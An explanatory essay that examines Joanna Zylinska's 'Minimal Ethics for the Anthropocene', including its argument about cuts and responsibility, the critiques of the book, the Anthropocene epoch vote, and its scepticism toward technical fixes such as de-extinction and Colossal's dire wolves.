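# Joanna Zylinska's "Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene" and its use for thinking about technology

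## What was the book written to answer?

Joanna Zylinska wrote *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (2014), a short open-access book, to find a way to think about the good life at a time when many scientists and journalists describe life on Earth as under threat. She tries to do this without building a moral system or fixing values in advance. Zylinska, a media philosopher and artist, was then Professor of New Media and Communications at Goldsmiths, University of London. A year earlier she had published an English translation of *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

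The scholar-run Open Humanities Press published the book in its Critical Climate Change series. It has ten chapters, which Zylinska calls short essays with one argument each, though the tenth is a list of twenty-one theses. She arranges them as a spiral, introducing an idea briefly and developing it in a later chapter, so a reader can start anywhere. Photographs from her series *Topia daedala* appear between the chapters. They are composites taken from both sides of a window, with the clouds outside laid over a sculptural arrangement indoors. When Zylinska announced the book on an art mailing list, she called the photographs an alternative visual track to the argument.

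The project began as a short piece on minimal ethics that Zylinska wrote as a wedding present for the artists Beth Stephens and Annie Sprinkle, who married Lake Kallavesi in Finland at an art festival in Kuopio in September 2012. They had already married the Earth, the Sea, the Snow and the Rocks. She took from the ceremony a way of working in which a philosopher makes ideas out of things and events as well as words, and gives up on systems in favor of small interventions.

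### The Anthropocene and the 2024 vote

The word "Anthropocene" in the title comes from Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist. According to the Geological Society, he blurted it out when he grew tired of hearing speakers describe alarming changes in "the Holocene", the official name for the epoch that began when the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago. He then found that Eugene Stoermer, an American lake ecologist, had coined the same word independently, and the two proposed it together.

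Crutzen and Stoermer (2000), in *The Anthropocene*, a two-page newsletter article, argued for a new epoch based on the size of the human effect. The human population had grown tenfold in three centuries. People had transformed 30 to 50 per cent of the land surface and were using more than half of all accessible fresh water. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen by more than 30 per cent and methane by more than 100 per cent. They dated the start of the epoch to the late eighteenth century, when, according to ice cores, greenhouse gases began to rise and James Watt was working on the steam engine, but they admitted that any particular date "seems somewhat arbitrary".

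Fourteen years later, when Zylinska was writing, people still disagreed about the Anthropocene's starting date. She lists people who begin it with farming about 8,000 years ago, others who begin it with the Industrial Revolution or the last fifty years of heavy consumption, and others who think it is still to come.

Geologists set up an Anthropocene Working Group in 2009 to assess whether evidence in recent sediments justified a new unit of geological time. In October 2023 the group proposed an epoch starting around 1950, with a reference site at Crawford Lake in Ontario, where sediment forms countable yearly layers. The layer for autumn 1952 records an early major rise in plutonium from nuclear weapons tests, as the philosopher of science José Luis Granados Mateo explains in Mapping Ignorance's *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (2026).

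The subcommission responsible for the period rejected the proposal on 4 March 2024. The vote was 12 against and 4 in favour, with 3 abstentions, according to the International Union of Geological Sciences in *The Anthropocene* (2024); The New York Times had first reported two abstentions. Critics pointed out that farming, industry and colonisation had changed the planet long before 1950. They also objected to an epoch shorter than a human lifetime, on a scale whose units run to thousands or millions of years. And they doubted that a single moment could mark the onset, since human effects began at different times in different places. Some geologists prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event", which needs no formal boundary, like the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere.

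Supporters of the proposal disputed the procedure at the time, and the dispute continues. *The Battle over the Anthropocene Resumes* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that four researchers called in the journal *Earth's Future* in October 2026 for the release of unpublished documents and an independent review; scientists involved in the decision reply that they followed the rules. The rejection still stands, and Granados Mateo wrote in May 2026 that no proposal to reopen the question had gained much support (*What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures*, Mapping Ignorance).

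None of this weakens Zylinska's book much, because she says she uses "Anthropocene" "as an ethical pointer rather than as a scientific descriptor". For her it names an obligation humans have towards the planet and the life on it, and an obligation to think critically about what those words mean. The critic Jason Groves, in his review *Living the Good Life after the End of the World* (2014), points out that she wrote an ethics *for* the Anthropocene rather than *of* it.

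An obligation of that kind depends on the facts that led Crutzen to propose the word, not on a boundary in an Ontario lake bed. If people had barely touched the planet, the word would have nothing to refer to. The geologists accepted those facts. When the IUGS and ICS, the two international bodies above the subcommission, approved the rejection, they called the Anthropocene "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

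Using the word more loosely also has drawbacks. In September 2026 Jan Zalasiewicz, a leading member of the Working Group, and colleagues again proposed a 1952 start. They argued partly that a definition covering any human influence on the environment hides how different the recent changes are from the earlier ones, as the Korean journalist Jeong Jong-o (2026) reports in *The Anthropocene Began in 1952*. This objection applies to Zylinska because she leaves the date open.

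The other cost seems to me-too-general language about "humans" as the culprit.

 

Groves lists rival names such as the Capitalocene, which puts the blame on an economic system, while "Anthropocene" puts it on the species. Zylinska says early on that her "we" is a problem because it groups together everyone whom philosophy and common sense have called human, and Groves thinks it may still be too broad. This is a more serious difficulty than the vote for a book about responsibility, because an obligation that falls on everyone equally gives little guidance about who should act first.

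### Emmott, Gray and Adorno

Zylinska starts from stories about human extinction. Her example is Stephen Emmott, then head of computational science research at Microsoft, who had turned a 2012 lecture at the Royal Court theatre in London into a book, *Ten Billion*. In an edited extract, *How to fit 10 billion people on one planet* (2013), Emmott argues that a growing population needs far more water, food, land, transport and energy, and that meeting those needs speeds up climate change. The result is "an unprecedented planetary emergency". Zylinska reports that Emmott thinks neither technology nor changed behaviour is likely to work, sums up the human position as "we are fucked", and would advise his son to "buy a gun".

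She finds "something both defeatist and narcissistic" in warnings of this kind and in the people who deliver them. She doesn't explain the charge of narcissism, but presumably she means that the advice reduces a planetary problem to defending one household. She adds that stories about the apocalypse are as old as storytelling.

This would fail as a reply to Emmott's forecast, because a defeatist forecast can be accurate, and the age of the genre is no evidence about its latest example. Someone who wanted to show that Emmott was wrong would have to go through his claims, as the energy writer Chris Goodall did in *Stephen Emmott's population book is unscientific*. Goodall found many factual mistakes but still agreed that warming of four degrees was a real likelihood. Zylinska promises to take seriously what scientists say about life and death, and she checks none of the figures, because she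 is objecting to the step from the forecast to the gun.

That quarrel matters only if it makes a difference which story people tell. The philosopher John Gray had denied something close to this in a review of Emmott's book, where he wrote, "The planet does not care about the stories that humans tell themselves". He added that it responds to what humans do. Zylinska agrees about the planet, but she answers that humans do care about their stories, and that stories are "performative", meaning that telling one can bring something about as well as describe it. (The standard example is a promise, since saying "I promise" creates an obligation.) She adds that this power has limits.

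I think the reply works up to a point, and Gray's own remark allows for it. If the planet responds to what people do, and stories change what people do, then stories affect the planet. But how much they affect it is an empirical question. A frightening lecture might send one listener to a gun shop and another to a political meeting, and Zylinska's opening chapter contains no evidence about which is more common, or about whether a gentler story would do better.

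Zylinska's model for a different story is *Minima Moralia*, which the German philosopher Theodor Adorno wrote in 1944 as a gift for his friend and collaborator Max Horkheimer. Its title inverts that of the *Magna Moralia*, or "Great Ethics", attributed to Aristotle, and its subtitle is *Reflections on a Damaged Life*. Adorno was writing about the Holocaust, and was appalled that people were already talking of "rebuilding culture" as though the murder of millions of Jews had been an interruption. He quoted the Austrian author Ferdinand Kürnberger's line "Life does not live", and thought modern life had dwindled to private life and then to mere consumption.

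Adorno's view seems as bleak as Emmott's, but Zylinska is interested in how Adorno, unlike Emmott, kept looking for traces of life in language and for some way of teaching "the good life", even on a very small scale. She adopts his persistence and his use of fragments, but she wants her book to be more affirmative than his, so she draws on feminist thought and on philosophers of life such as Henri Bergson.

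The parallel is loose, because Adorno was responding to a crime that had perpetrators and victims, while Zylinska is responding largely to a predicted catastrophe. Groves observes that in the present mass extinction nobody can reliably tell the perpetrators from the victims. So Zylinska can learn from *Minima Moralia* how to go on thinking in bad times, but she can't use it to work out who owes what to whom.

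### Reasoning without total control

Zylinska calls her way of thinking "a post-masculinist rationality", adapting the political theorist Darin Barney's idea of post-masculinist courage. Barney was drawing on Wendy Brown, another political theorist, who had imagined a post-masculinist politics that would reconcile freedom with love and recognition. For Barney, this courage means facing what one cannot control and beginning something whose outcome one cannot predict. Barney contrasts it with the bravado of men who try to control everything around them by instrumental reason, which considers only the means to an end. Such courage need not be feminine, Barney says, though it is very likely to be feminist.

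e-flux's *Scenes from a Conceptual History of Courage* offers an example from outside Zylinska's book, comparing Brown's idea with Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow nation in Montana. The Crow had a warrior's idea of courage, tied to a way of life that depended on the buffalo. When the buffalo disappeared, acting bravely in the old way no longer made sense, and the Crow had to work out what else courage could be.

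Zylinska extends the idea from courage to reasoning. She wants a "more speculative, less directional" kind of thought that keeps the thinker's body and situation in view. This makes her suspicious of ontology, the branch of philosophy that sets out what exists. She sees grand accounts of what exists as ways of mastering the world and then presenting it to others as fact. She says in a parenthesis that she doesn't deny there are things outside human thought, and adds only that they become less objective than philosophers would like as soon as philosophers start describing them.

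She also says that this rationality is "by no means non- or anti-rationalist". Whether she can say so depends on what she is giving up. People can reason about means and ends without wanting total control. An engineer who works out how high to build a flood wall, and plans for the day the water comes over it, is reasoning instrumentally without any illusion of mastery. If Zylinska objects only to the desire for total control, most careful planners could agree with her. But she also says that an ethics for the Anthropocene should promote "non-instrumental modes of thinking", which sounds like a wider objection, and she doesn't say in the opening chapter how much ordinary planning she would keep.

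Zylinska takes the word "Anthropocene" in her title from the scientists Crutzen and Stoermer, but leaves out their aim of managing the environment. They ended their article by setting researchers and engineers the task of guiding mankind towards "global, sustainable, environmental management".

### Environmental ethics and the earlier *Bioethics*

Zylinska says her ethics is "not just an updated form" of environmental ethics, because environmental ethics needs an identifiable environment, out there, which people can damage or protect. She doesn't think there is such a thing. Following the ecological critic Timothy Morton, she also rejects the idea of an unspoiled Nature that people could recover. Her subject is relations between things of very different sizes, including stem cells, flowers, dogs, rivers, electricity pylons, computer networks and planets. The nearest label she can find is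 "an ethics of life".

Groves, a sympathetic reader, isn't convinced by the separation. No environment is now free of human artefacts, so an environmental ethics for this century would have to include the pylons anyway, and Groves would like to read the book as one. Groves also doubts that the book is much use at a regional scale. Oil spills, polluted waterways and pesticides that endanger insects are fairly discrete problems that people can prevent, and being told that everything is connected doesn't help them do so. That seems right to me, and it is a real drawback of no longer treating the environment as an object, because a law against dumping waste in a river has to treat the river as a distinct thing with boundaries.

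Zylinska developed the book's idea of obligation before she applied it to the Anthropocene. In *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* (2009) she argued that ethics comes before ontology, an idea she took from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom a person is already answerable to others before forming any theory of what they are. It troubled her, and still did in 2014, that for Levinas the ethical demand always comes from another human being. In her bioethics she therefore widened the range of things that can make a demand on a person, and called for a response that is more than a reaction.

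*Minimal Ethics* keeps that wider obligation and extends it across every scale. It differs from the earlier work mainly in purpose, since Zylinska says she is now less concerned with criticising other theories of ethics than with sketching a positive proposal. She still holds that, although a river or a dog may make a demand, the work of reflecting on it and answering for the response falls to humans, as far as she can tell.

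## What does a minimal ethics ask of people, and can it do without fixed values?

Zylinska asks people to take responsibility for the changes they knowingly make to the world, and to examine their own values before acting on them. She gives no list of duties. She calls her ethics "non-normative", meaning that it neither starts from fixed values nor sets firm ones along the way. It can work without a list of duties, but it still needs values, and the book contains several.

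### From process to responsibility

The book closes with twenty-one theses. Most are one sentence long, and Zylinska admits that they may read more like poetry. The first six describe the world, the next ten describe ethics as a response to it, and the last five deal with politics, violence and value. Together with the earlier chapters, the theses form a five-step argument.

1. The world is process. Henri Bergson argued in *Creative Evolution* (1907) that time is a continuous flow, which he called duration, and that the intellect misses it because it can only work by carving the flow into "solids". Zylinska agrees that the universe constantly unfolds (thesis 1).
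2. Entities are temporary stabilisations of that process. A species is one example, since descent is continuous and biologists draw a line across it. Nobody planned any of these entities and none of them had to exist, humans included (theses 2 and 3). She doesn't conclude that only process is real. She quotes the philosopher Jacques Derrida's reply that process always includes halts, and treats "process" and "entity" as working terms for changes at different speeds (thesis 4).
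3. Cuts produce the entities. Here she follows Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, for whom individuals emerge from their relations and do not exist before them. A cut settles for the time being where one thing stops and another starts. Many cuts happen in matter without any human agent. People make others with language or tools, and Zylinska told CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a Barcelona cultural centre, that a photographer literally makes one with each picture.
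4. People make few of these cuts consciously. Most have nothing to do with ethics, and "ethical events are rare" (theses 14 and 15).
5. Ethics means answering for the conscious ones. People can't help responding to what is around them, since ignoring something is also a response, but they can refuse responsibility for how they respond (theses 10 to 12).

Pilsch's favourable review, *Ethical Models for Nonhuman, Collective Rhetoric* (2017), describes the argument more broadly, as the claim that the act of cutting is itself ethics. On that reading, picking out a desk from its surroundings (Pilsch's example) would be an ethical act, which Zylinska's theses 14 and 15 rule out.

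The step from cutting to responsibility doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A glacier cuts a valley but isn't responsible for it. Zylinska needs a further premise, that a creature able to reflect on its acts ought to answer for them. She comes close to supplying it when she admits to "one minimal assumption", a conviction that people have a responsibility to engage with life, and cites Socrates on the unexamined life. But someone who believed that the world consists of solid, separate objects could accept the same duty, so Bergson and Barad contribute less to the obligation than their place in the book suggests. Their main contribution is to warn that categories are themselves cuts. Anyone who begins with "the animal" or "Africa" and then looks for good ways to manage it has already made a cut, perhaps a bad one, without noticing.

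### A demand without a face

In thesis 8 Zylinska restates the priority of ethics over ontology, calling ethics "stronger". Levinas had called ontology a "philosophy of power", because the person who knows reduces whatever they meet to concepts they already possess. She means that the ethical demand has the first claim on a person, not that it comes earlier in time. Someone who hears a shout from a canal is obliged to help even if they haven't settled what a person is.

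Her own theses are in tension with this, since the first six are statements about what exists. She partly concedes the point when she writes that ethical statements are always partly ontological, because they "stabilize and organize the universe for us". That leaves philosophers with a rule of modesty, "to keep a check on one's ontologizing ambitions". In the chapter on ontology, she applies it to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, whose imagery of piercing and rigidity she mocks for several pages.

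Zylinska takes from Levinas the idea of an obligation that comes before choice and binds the person addressed whether or not anyone returns the favour. She also takes his thought that nobody's "place in the sun" was originally theirs, so everyone must account for the room they take up. Levinas restricted the demand to the human face, which she calls a scientific and historical error more than a philosophical one, because he defined humans as speaking beings with faces and overlooked the many other ways in which sentient beings touch one another. She asks whether people really know with whom they can enter into a discourse: "a refugee? a dolphin? a computer bot?"

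Zylinska loses more than she acknowledges by dropping Levinas's idea of the face. Levinas read in the face a command not to kill, so his ethical demand had some content from the start. Zylinska's list of things to which people may have to relate responsibly includes microbes and clouds, and it is hard to see what responsibility to a cloud would rule out. Her ethics widens the obligation but gives much less guidance about how to respond.

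Zylinska uses "human singularity", as distinct from human supremacy, to mean that the task of responding falls to humans. Other animals communicate, use tools and feel emotions, and she allows that some may turn out to be better than people at empathy or fairness. She reserves the word "ethics" for giving an account of such behaviour through philosophy, storytelling and art. Jarzębowska (2020), in *Etyka w epoce człowieka*, a review from the standpoint of animal studies, finds this restriction problematic because more and more research points to evolutionary foundations for morality. But to challenge Zylinska's definition, research would have to show that chimpanzees, for example, argue about whether sharing food is right, not just that they share it fairly.

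Zylinska's idea of the cut brings violence into her theory, because to relate to anything is to shape it, which can mean destroying, hurting or killing it. A farmer who grows vegetables clears land and kills slugs, and one who refused to do either would have to get vegetables from someone who did. Zylinska therefore disagrees with Timothy Morton, who in her reading hopes to overcome violence. She thinks people can only reduce it and reflect on it, and she quotes the theorist Donna Haraway's warning that those who do such things should never be left "in moral comfort". She also borrows Levinas's idea of a "good violence", the upheaval inside a person who has to face someone different.

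### The kettle

Timothy Clark, a literary critic, describes people who fill the kettle with just enough water for their tea, or buy a car that uses slightly less petrol, and think they are saving the planet. Clark calls this a derangement of proportion. Pilsch considers it the most important theoretical concept in Zylinska's book.

Bringing half a litre of tap water to the boil takes about 0.05 kilowatt-hours. Someone who avoids boiling that much unneeded water four times a day saves roughly 70 kilowatt-hours a year, about the energy in eight litres of petrol. If a whole population did this, the total saving would be larger but would remain the same small share of the population's energy use. Zylinska contrasts such efforts with figures she takes from Emmott: a 2012 deal in which Exxon agreed to invest up to $500 billion in Arctic oil and gas in Russia's Kara Sea, and nearly 200 new British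 licences to drill in the North Sea at around the same time.

Zylinska objects to treating acts like half-filling a kettle as the answer to climate change, though not to the acts themselves, because it makes climate change a matter of private virtue. She told CCCB Lab that it shifts responsibility from states, institutions and global capital to individuals, until peeing in the shower counts as the equivalent of what oil companies should be doing. This fits awkwardly with the idea she takes from Levinas that responsibility is only ever mine. She tries to resolve the tension by saying that responsibility is singular in ethics and shared in politics, but she doesn't explain how one becomes the other.

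Clark's criticism extends to scholars, who place "the planet" at a distance as if it were an object and then propose to act on it. Zylinska's remedy is to think on a "universal scale", which means remembering that every description comes from someone in a particular place who has picked one level of detail and left out the others. Despite the phrase, she calls her ethics "decidedly non-universalist" and says that universally applicable values don't exist. In the interview she compares thinking on this scale to looking at ourselves from space and then coming back down, and warns against what Haraway calls the "god-trick", the pretence of seeing from everywhere at once.

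People then have to choose a scale to work at. Zylinska and her co-author Sarah Kember suggest a "Goldilocks principle" of choosing the scale that is "just right" for the case while keeping the wider context in mind. This partly answers Groves, who doubted that the book could help much with regional problems such as oil spills, since the right scale for a spill may well be one stretch of coast. But Zylinska offers no method for finding the right scale, and any method would depend on what people were trying to achieve. Half-filling a kettle, for example, looks absurd only to someone who already thinks that limiting damage to the climate matters. Someone who wanted a smaller electricity bill would find the same habit sensible.

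### Telling a better cut from a worse one

Zylinska writes that her ethics is less about building a better world than about "making better cuts". She also quotes, with approval, the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's view that life is an amoral force and that nothing in it distinguishes in advance between the growth of a cancer and the growth of a pregnancy. Surgeons who remove a tumour from a pregnant patient and leave the pregnancy alone have, on most views, cut well. They relied on the patient's wish to live and to have the child, both of which they valued before operating, rather than on anything they learned from the flow of life.

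Zylinska writes in thesis 18 that ethics entails violence but "should also work towards minimizing violence", and in thesis 19 that "ethics itself needs no prior values". These are hard to reconcile, because anyone who accepts thesis 18 already believes, before looking at any case, that a cut is better if it does less violence. They also need a way to measure violence. Zylinska is willing to grant the philosopher Matthew Calarco's claim that just naming something does violence to it, so naming a river and poisoning it both count. She denies that all violence is morally equivalent, and presumably thinks the poisoning is worse, but she gives no way to rank the two.

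Jarzębowska presses the point hardest, asking whether a flat ontology, which puts every kind of thing on the same footing, must bring a flat ethics with it. She finds the levelling of a dog, a computer network, a planet and a cell culture as paralysing as it is liberating, because it leaves people without guidance for everyday decisions. She asks whether anyone has obligations to electricity pylons and, if so, on what basis. Most animal ethicists use sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, to decide which beings count morally, and they can redraw that line as zoologists and neurobiologists learn more. She also finds it odd that a book on ethics for the Anthropocene passes over industrial animal farming, which produces a significant share of greenhouse gas emissions.

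"Levelling" isn't quite fair, since Zylinska writes in Thesis 6 that things "do not all matter in the same way", and elsewhere that people should take responsibility for a fellow human and for a slime mould, though not necessarily in the same way. But she lacks a reason why the dog should count for more than the pylon. Sentience would provide one, but she is wary of it because she thinks that admitting dolphins and apes to the moral community for their resemblance to humans keeps humans as the standard by which everything is judged. Jarzębowska grants that this worry has some force, but mentions the octopus, whose case suggests that a creature can feel without being like us.

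Groves, reviewing the book for its publisher's site, calls it "an ethics of the incision" and raises a different problem. He imagines an environmentalist killjoy who sees novel cuts into life as "creative accounting", like carbon trading and corporate sustainability schemes. The objection has some merit, because a company that clears a forest and offsets the loss on paper has also thoughtfully redrawn the boundaries between entities. Groves answers that Zylinska doesn't treat humans as managers or stewards separate from nature. But that rules out only one attitude, and a company could adopt her language of entanglement and still clear the forest.

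Zylinska's first defence is the minimal assumption itself. She more or less admits that it is a value, but it is a thin one because it requires people to examine life without specifying what they should conclude. A mining company could examine life carefully and still decide to dig. In the chapter on art, she adds three "injunctions": to protect the possibility of life's unfolding (though not any particular form of life), to cut well into life, and to respond well to life already formed. The first has some substance, since an act that ended all life would violate it. The other two depend entirely on what "well" means.

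Zylinska does better in Thesis 21, where she leaves goodness to be "worked out by humans in the political realm", in relation with nonhuman entities and with regard to them. This is a respectable position. A jury can agree on how to reach a verdict without agreeing on the verdict beforehand, and a society might do the same with its values. But a procedure also has values built into it, about who gets a hearing and what counts as a reason. The requirement to decide with regard to nonhumans, such as rivers, which can't take part in the decision themselves, is one of these values, and Zylinska fixes it before the politics starts.

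Her interview with CCCB Lab suggests a more modest reading. Asked about the word "non-normative", she explains that she didn't want to issue "ten commandments" telling people to recycle. Later she says that humans can reduce violence because they are "driven by the principles of justice and non-harm". If she rejects only a fixed code and accepts broad principles that people interpret and revise, theses 18 and 19 no longer conflict, but "non-normative" is the wrong word for her ethics.

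The philosopher Alexis Shotwell, whose *Against Purity* (2016) Pilsch reviews alongside Zylinska's book, has a better answer. Shotwell separates normativity, the claim that something is good or acceptable, from normalisation, the disciplinary process that enforces such claims. She holds that politics is impossible without normativity, and proposes "open normativities" that people craft together. Nearly all of Zylinska's complaints about moral codes are about normalisation. The exception is her statement that universal values "cannot exist". She says this doesn't make her a relativist because context is inevitable, but a relativist would say the same about context, so her denial needs a better argument.

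### Ethics before politics

Because Zylinska leaves goodness to politics, she also faces the charge that people talk about ethics instead of engaging in politics. Badiou makes a version of this charge in *Ethics*, where he argues that Western governments use the language of human rights and victimhood to justify their interventions, and that indignant sympathy has replaced any positive political vision. Zylinska shares the worry but thinks that what he calls ethics is actually moralism, the scolding that continues after people have stopped examining their morals.

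For Zylinska, ethics comes before politics and prepares for it. She argues that many political projects have failed because their supporters would not examine their own idea of the good, and that one group's "better tomorrow" is likely to be somebody else's horror. She writes that no political urgency could justify skipping this examination.

Zylinska doesn't expect the politics that follows from her ethics to end in agreement. She takes "the democratic paradox" from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. This is the idea that a liberal principle such as human rights, pushed to its logical conclusion, always endangers rights that someone already has. People can negotiate such conflicts but never finally resolve them. The dams in India that Zylinska mentions, following the writer Arundhati Roy, are a fair example, because their reservoirs covered land where people lived. Roy also asks what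 happens "once democracy has been used up", since in her view it has fused with the free market into a machine for profit. Zylinska quotes the question and takes it seriously, which complicates thesis 21, because that thesis entrusts the definition of goodness to democracy, and she fears democracy may be exhausted.

Zylinska also takes her main argument against Jane Bennett from Mouffe. Bennett's *Vibrant Matter* (2010) describes worms, metals and hurricanes as political participants with different degrees of power. Zylinska agrees that agency extends beyond humans, but she objects to Bennett's hope that attention to the turbulence of matter will foster "human decency", because that hope assumes a group of nice people who already agree on what decency is. She pictures them buying organic food at farmers' markets, and says Bennett makes matter sound like a "bubbly friend". She adds that the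 philosopher who brings mute objects into politics is still the one speaking. Zylinska (2017), in *Encountering the Anthropocene*, later warned against an "uncritical and moralistic focus on materiality".

The criticism of Bennett's appeal to "decency" is a good one, but it also applies to Zylinska. Like "decency", the words "better" and "well" in *Minimal Ethics* rely on a judgement that readers are supposed to share already. Zylinska's advantage is that she expects readers to disagree about that judgement. But this does not help them settle a particular dispute, such as one over a dam, when one side has to lose.

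It is also unclear how long the preparation should take. For Levinas, "before" referred to a claim that takes priority, but in the chapter on politics it seems to refer to time. Zylinska suggests there that thinking may be the most political thing people can do about the Anthropocene "before we go and do anything else", and she told CCCB Lab that she wanted to slow the response down. Meanwhile, oil companies such as Exxon go on drilling. Her argument doesn't rule out acting on existing values while examining them, as most political movements do.

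Groves notes that *Minimal Ethics* contains no call for climate justice and no petition to keep fossil fuels in the ground, and expects some readers to find this irresponsible. Zylinska had met a similar complaint about an earlier book, in which she invited readers to consider opening all borders but declined to recommend the policy. A reviewer in *Other Voices* judged that approach fruitful for academic discussion "but hardly for policymakers on the ground". In *Minimal Ethics* she concedes that her approach "may seem terribly ineffective", but replies that grander programmes have been ineffective too. One of her examples is Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which raised awareness but, she says, can't easily be shown to have changed behaviour on any meaningful scale. She offers no evidence that her own book would change behaviour more than the film did.

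## What does the book say about technology and large technical fixes?

Many of the grand programmes that Zylinska doubts are technical, but she isn't against technology. She thinks technology has been part of being human from the start, so an ethics that opposed it would reject part of what humans are. She criticises solutionism, the habit of treating a political or ethical problem as a technical one that the right device will solve.

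### Technical from the start

Zylinska follows the French philosophers Derrida and Bernard Stiegler, who hold that technics belongs to human life from its origin, contrary to the usual story that humans came first and invented tools later. Stiegler starts from a Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the other animals and has nothing left for humans, who then have to rely on fire and craft. Zylinska makes a similar point about infancy. People are born unable to move around, communicate or change their surroundings, and they have to learn all this from others.

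Zylinska concludes that ethics is itself "a form of technics" and can't serve as "a human weapon against technology". Its task is to work out "how to manage technics well". She adds that humans being technical doesn't make all interventions in the human body or the environment morally equal. The qualification is necessary because spectacles and nerve gas are both technics, so anyone who accepts Stiegler's argument needs a reason other than artificiality to object to nerve gas.

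In her chapter on humanity, Zylinska warns of two bad ways to manage technics. One is moralism, the unexamined scolding that she thinks Badiou mistakes for ethics. The other is to hand authority to technology without examining its assumptions about ends and means. A city council that wanted fewer road deaths could make the first mistake by lecturing drivers. It could make the second by buying software to set speed limits and treating the results as settled, even though someone had to decide how to weigh driving time against lives.

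### Lem and the violence cure

Much of her scepticism comes from Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which she translated. For Lem, evolution had no plan. He describes it as opportunistic, short-sighted, miserly and extravagant, and compares the appearance of new phyla (major groups of organisms) to a lottery that very often has no top prize. Animals had walked on two feet many times before humans did. If nobody designed humans, technology has no original design to spoil, and Lem doesn't mourn the changes it makes to them.

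But an unplanned creature also has no guarantee that it can handle what it learns. Lem wrote that man knows more about his dangerous tendencies than he did a century ago and will know still more in another century, and added, "Then he will make use of it". Zylinska calls this an argument by subtraction. It assumes only that nothing in people or in the world stops them from using knowledge for harm as well as good, not that they are wicked. Laws and moral codes might stop them, but she thinks these usually come too late.

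Politics and ethics don't always lag behind technology. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on safety rules, before anyone had come to harm. This is consistent with Zylinska's claim, which is only that politics and ethics lag "in most cases", but it shows that the lag isn't inevitable.

In his novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), Lem satirizes the technical fix through "betrization", which Zylinska describes as a procedure that tames the violent impulses of every human fetus. The hero, an astronaut who comes home after more than a century, finds a peaceful society whose members have also lost their appetite for risk. Zylinska reads betrization as an ironic comment on the belief that any cure for human evil must be technical. She finds the same belief, without the irony, in Emmott's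 *Ten Billion* and in the widespread use of antidepressants and ADHD drugs.

Antidepressants are a poor comparison for betrization. A patient who asks a doctor for them usually wants relief from misery and can later decide to stop, whereas a fetus has no say. A school that medicated its pupils to keep classrooms quiet would be a closer comparison. Betrization is sinister mostly because it is compulsory and universal, and a compulsory course of moral instruction could be sinister in the same way.

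### The passenger pigeon

Zylinska works out her objections most fully in the case of de-extinction, the attempt to bring back extinct species. Billions of passenger pigeons once lived in eastern North America, and the last, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, according to National Geographic. Researchers proposed to recover passenger pigeon DNA from preserved specimens and put it into a living relative, the band-tailed pigeon, which would act as a surrogate parent. The environmentalist Stewart Brand, the project's best-known advocate, said in 2013 that people now had the ability, "and maybe the moral obligation", to repair some of the damage they had done to nature.

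Zylinska objects that the plan treats a bird as a separate thing that people can return to a landscape, although organisms and their surroundings form each other. This is a strong objection in the pigeon's case. A 2013 article in National Geographic said that the plants the pigeon lived among probably survive, but that land use had changed far too much for its habitat to be intact. The article also cited the Arabian oryx, which conservationists bred in captivity and returned to Oman. The oryx's numbers then fell so low that its reserve lost World Heritage status.

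The objection doesn't apply to every supporter of de-extinction, though. The biologist Beth Shapiro wants to bring back keystone species, on which many others depend, because of their effects on their surroundings. *Can Science Go Back to the Future?*, a review of Shapiro's work in The Nation, explains that large herbivores, for example, turn over the soil, carry seeds in their dung and make room for other plants by grazing on woody ones. Zylinska might still doubt that bringing them back would work, but she couldn't object that Shapiro ignores how animals relate to their surroundings.

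Zylinska also sees a derangement of scale, since reviving a few species that people find useful or cute does very little about a mass extinction. She quotes Scientific American's 2013 editorial *Why Efforts to Bring Extinct Species Back from the Dead*, which warned of "a false promise that technology alone can solve our ongoing environmental woes" and pointed out that some 20,000 living species were in grave danger. She doesn't mention that the editorial also conceded that extinct versions of genes might help animals such as the black-footed ferret and the northern white rhino, which have lost a dangerous amount of genetic diversity.

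Zylinska's most philosophical objection is to the idea of life as code. Thinking of a species as a sequence of data that researchers can move between bodies reduces the body to a container. Life on this view is "another version of 'the soul'", she writes, because it could leave one body and enter another unchanged.

### Five white wolves

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had re-created the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits to a grey wolf's genome, put the edited nucleus into a dog's egg and used a dog as the surrogate mother. Three pups were born. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne objects that the two species differ at about 12 million DNA bases (Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*). Shapiro, now Colossal's chief science officer, told Scientific American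 that they share 99.5 per cent of their DNA. The two figures agree, since half a per cent of the roughly 2.4 billion bases in a wolf's genome is 12 million.

Within two weeks, the Canid Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected the company's claim, writing in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the pups "are not dire wolves". The group also did not accept them as proxies, or stand-ins. It found no evidence that they differed from grey wolves in appearance or behaviour, and noted that the mammoths and giant ground sloths dire wolves hunted are extinct. The zoologist Philip Seddon, who had chaired the IUCN working group on such proxies, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". The geneticist Greger Larson agreed that this was not true de-extinction but still thought it an exciting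 advance, according to the California Conservation Genomics Project's *Brad Shaffer weighs in on Colossal’s dire wolf “de-extinction” claims*.

Shapiro has since said that the animals are grey wolves, and Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes her in its title. She had defended the name "dire wolf" by defining a species by its appearance, while most scientists define it by which animals can breed together and have fertile offspring. The company still uses the name, and announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, on 1 December 2026 in Colossal Biosciences' *Colossal Welcomes Two New Dire Wolf Pups* (2026). Christina Larson reports in National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) that all five animals belong on a guarded reserve at a secret location, partly because nobody knows what would happen if they roamed free.

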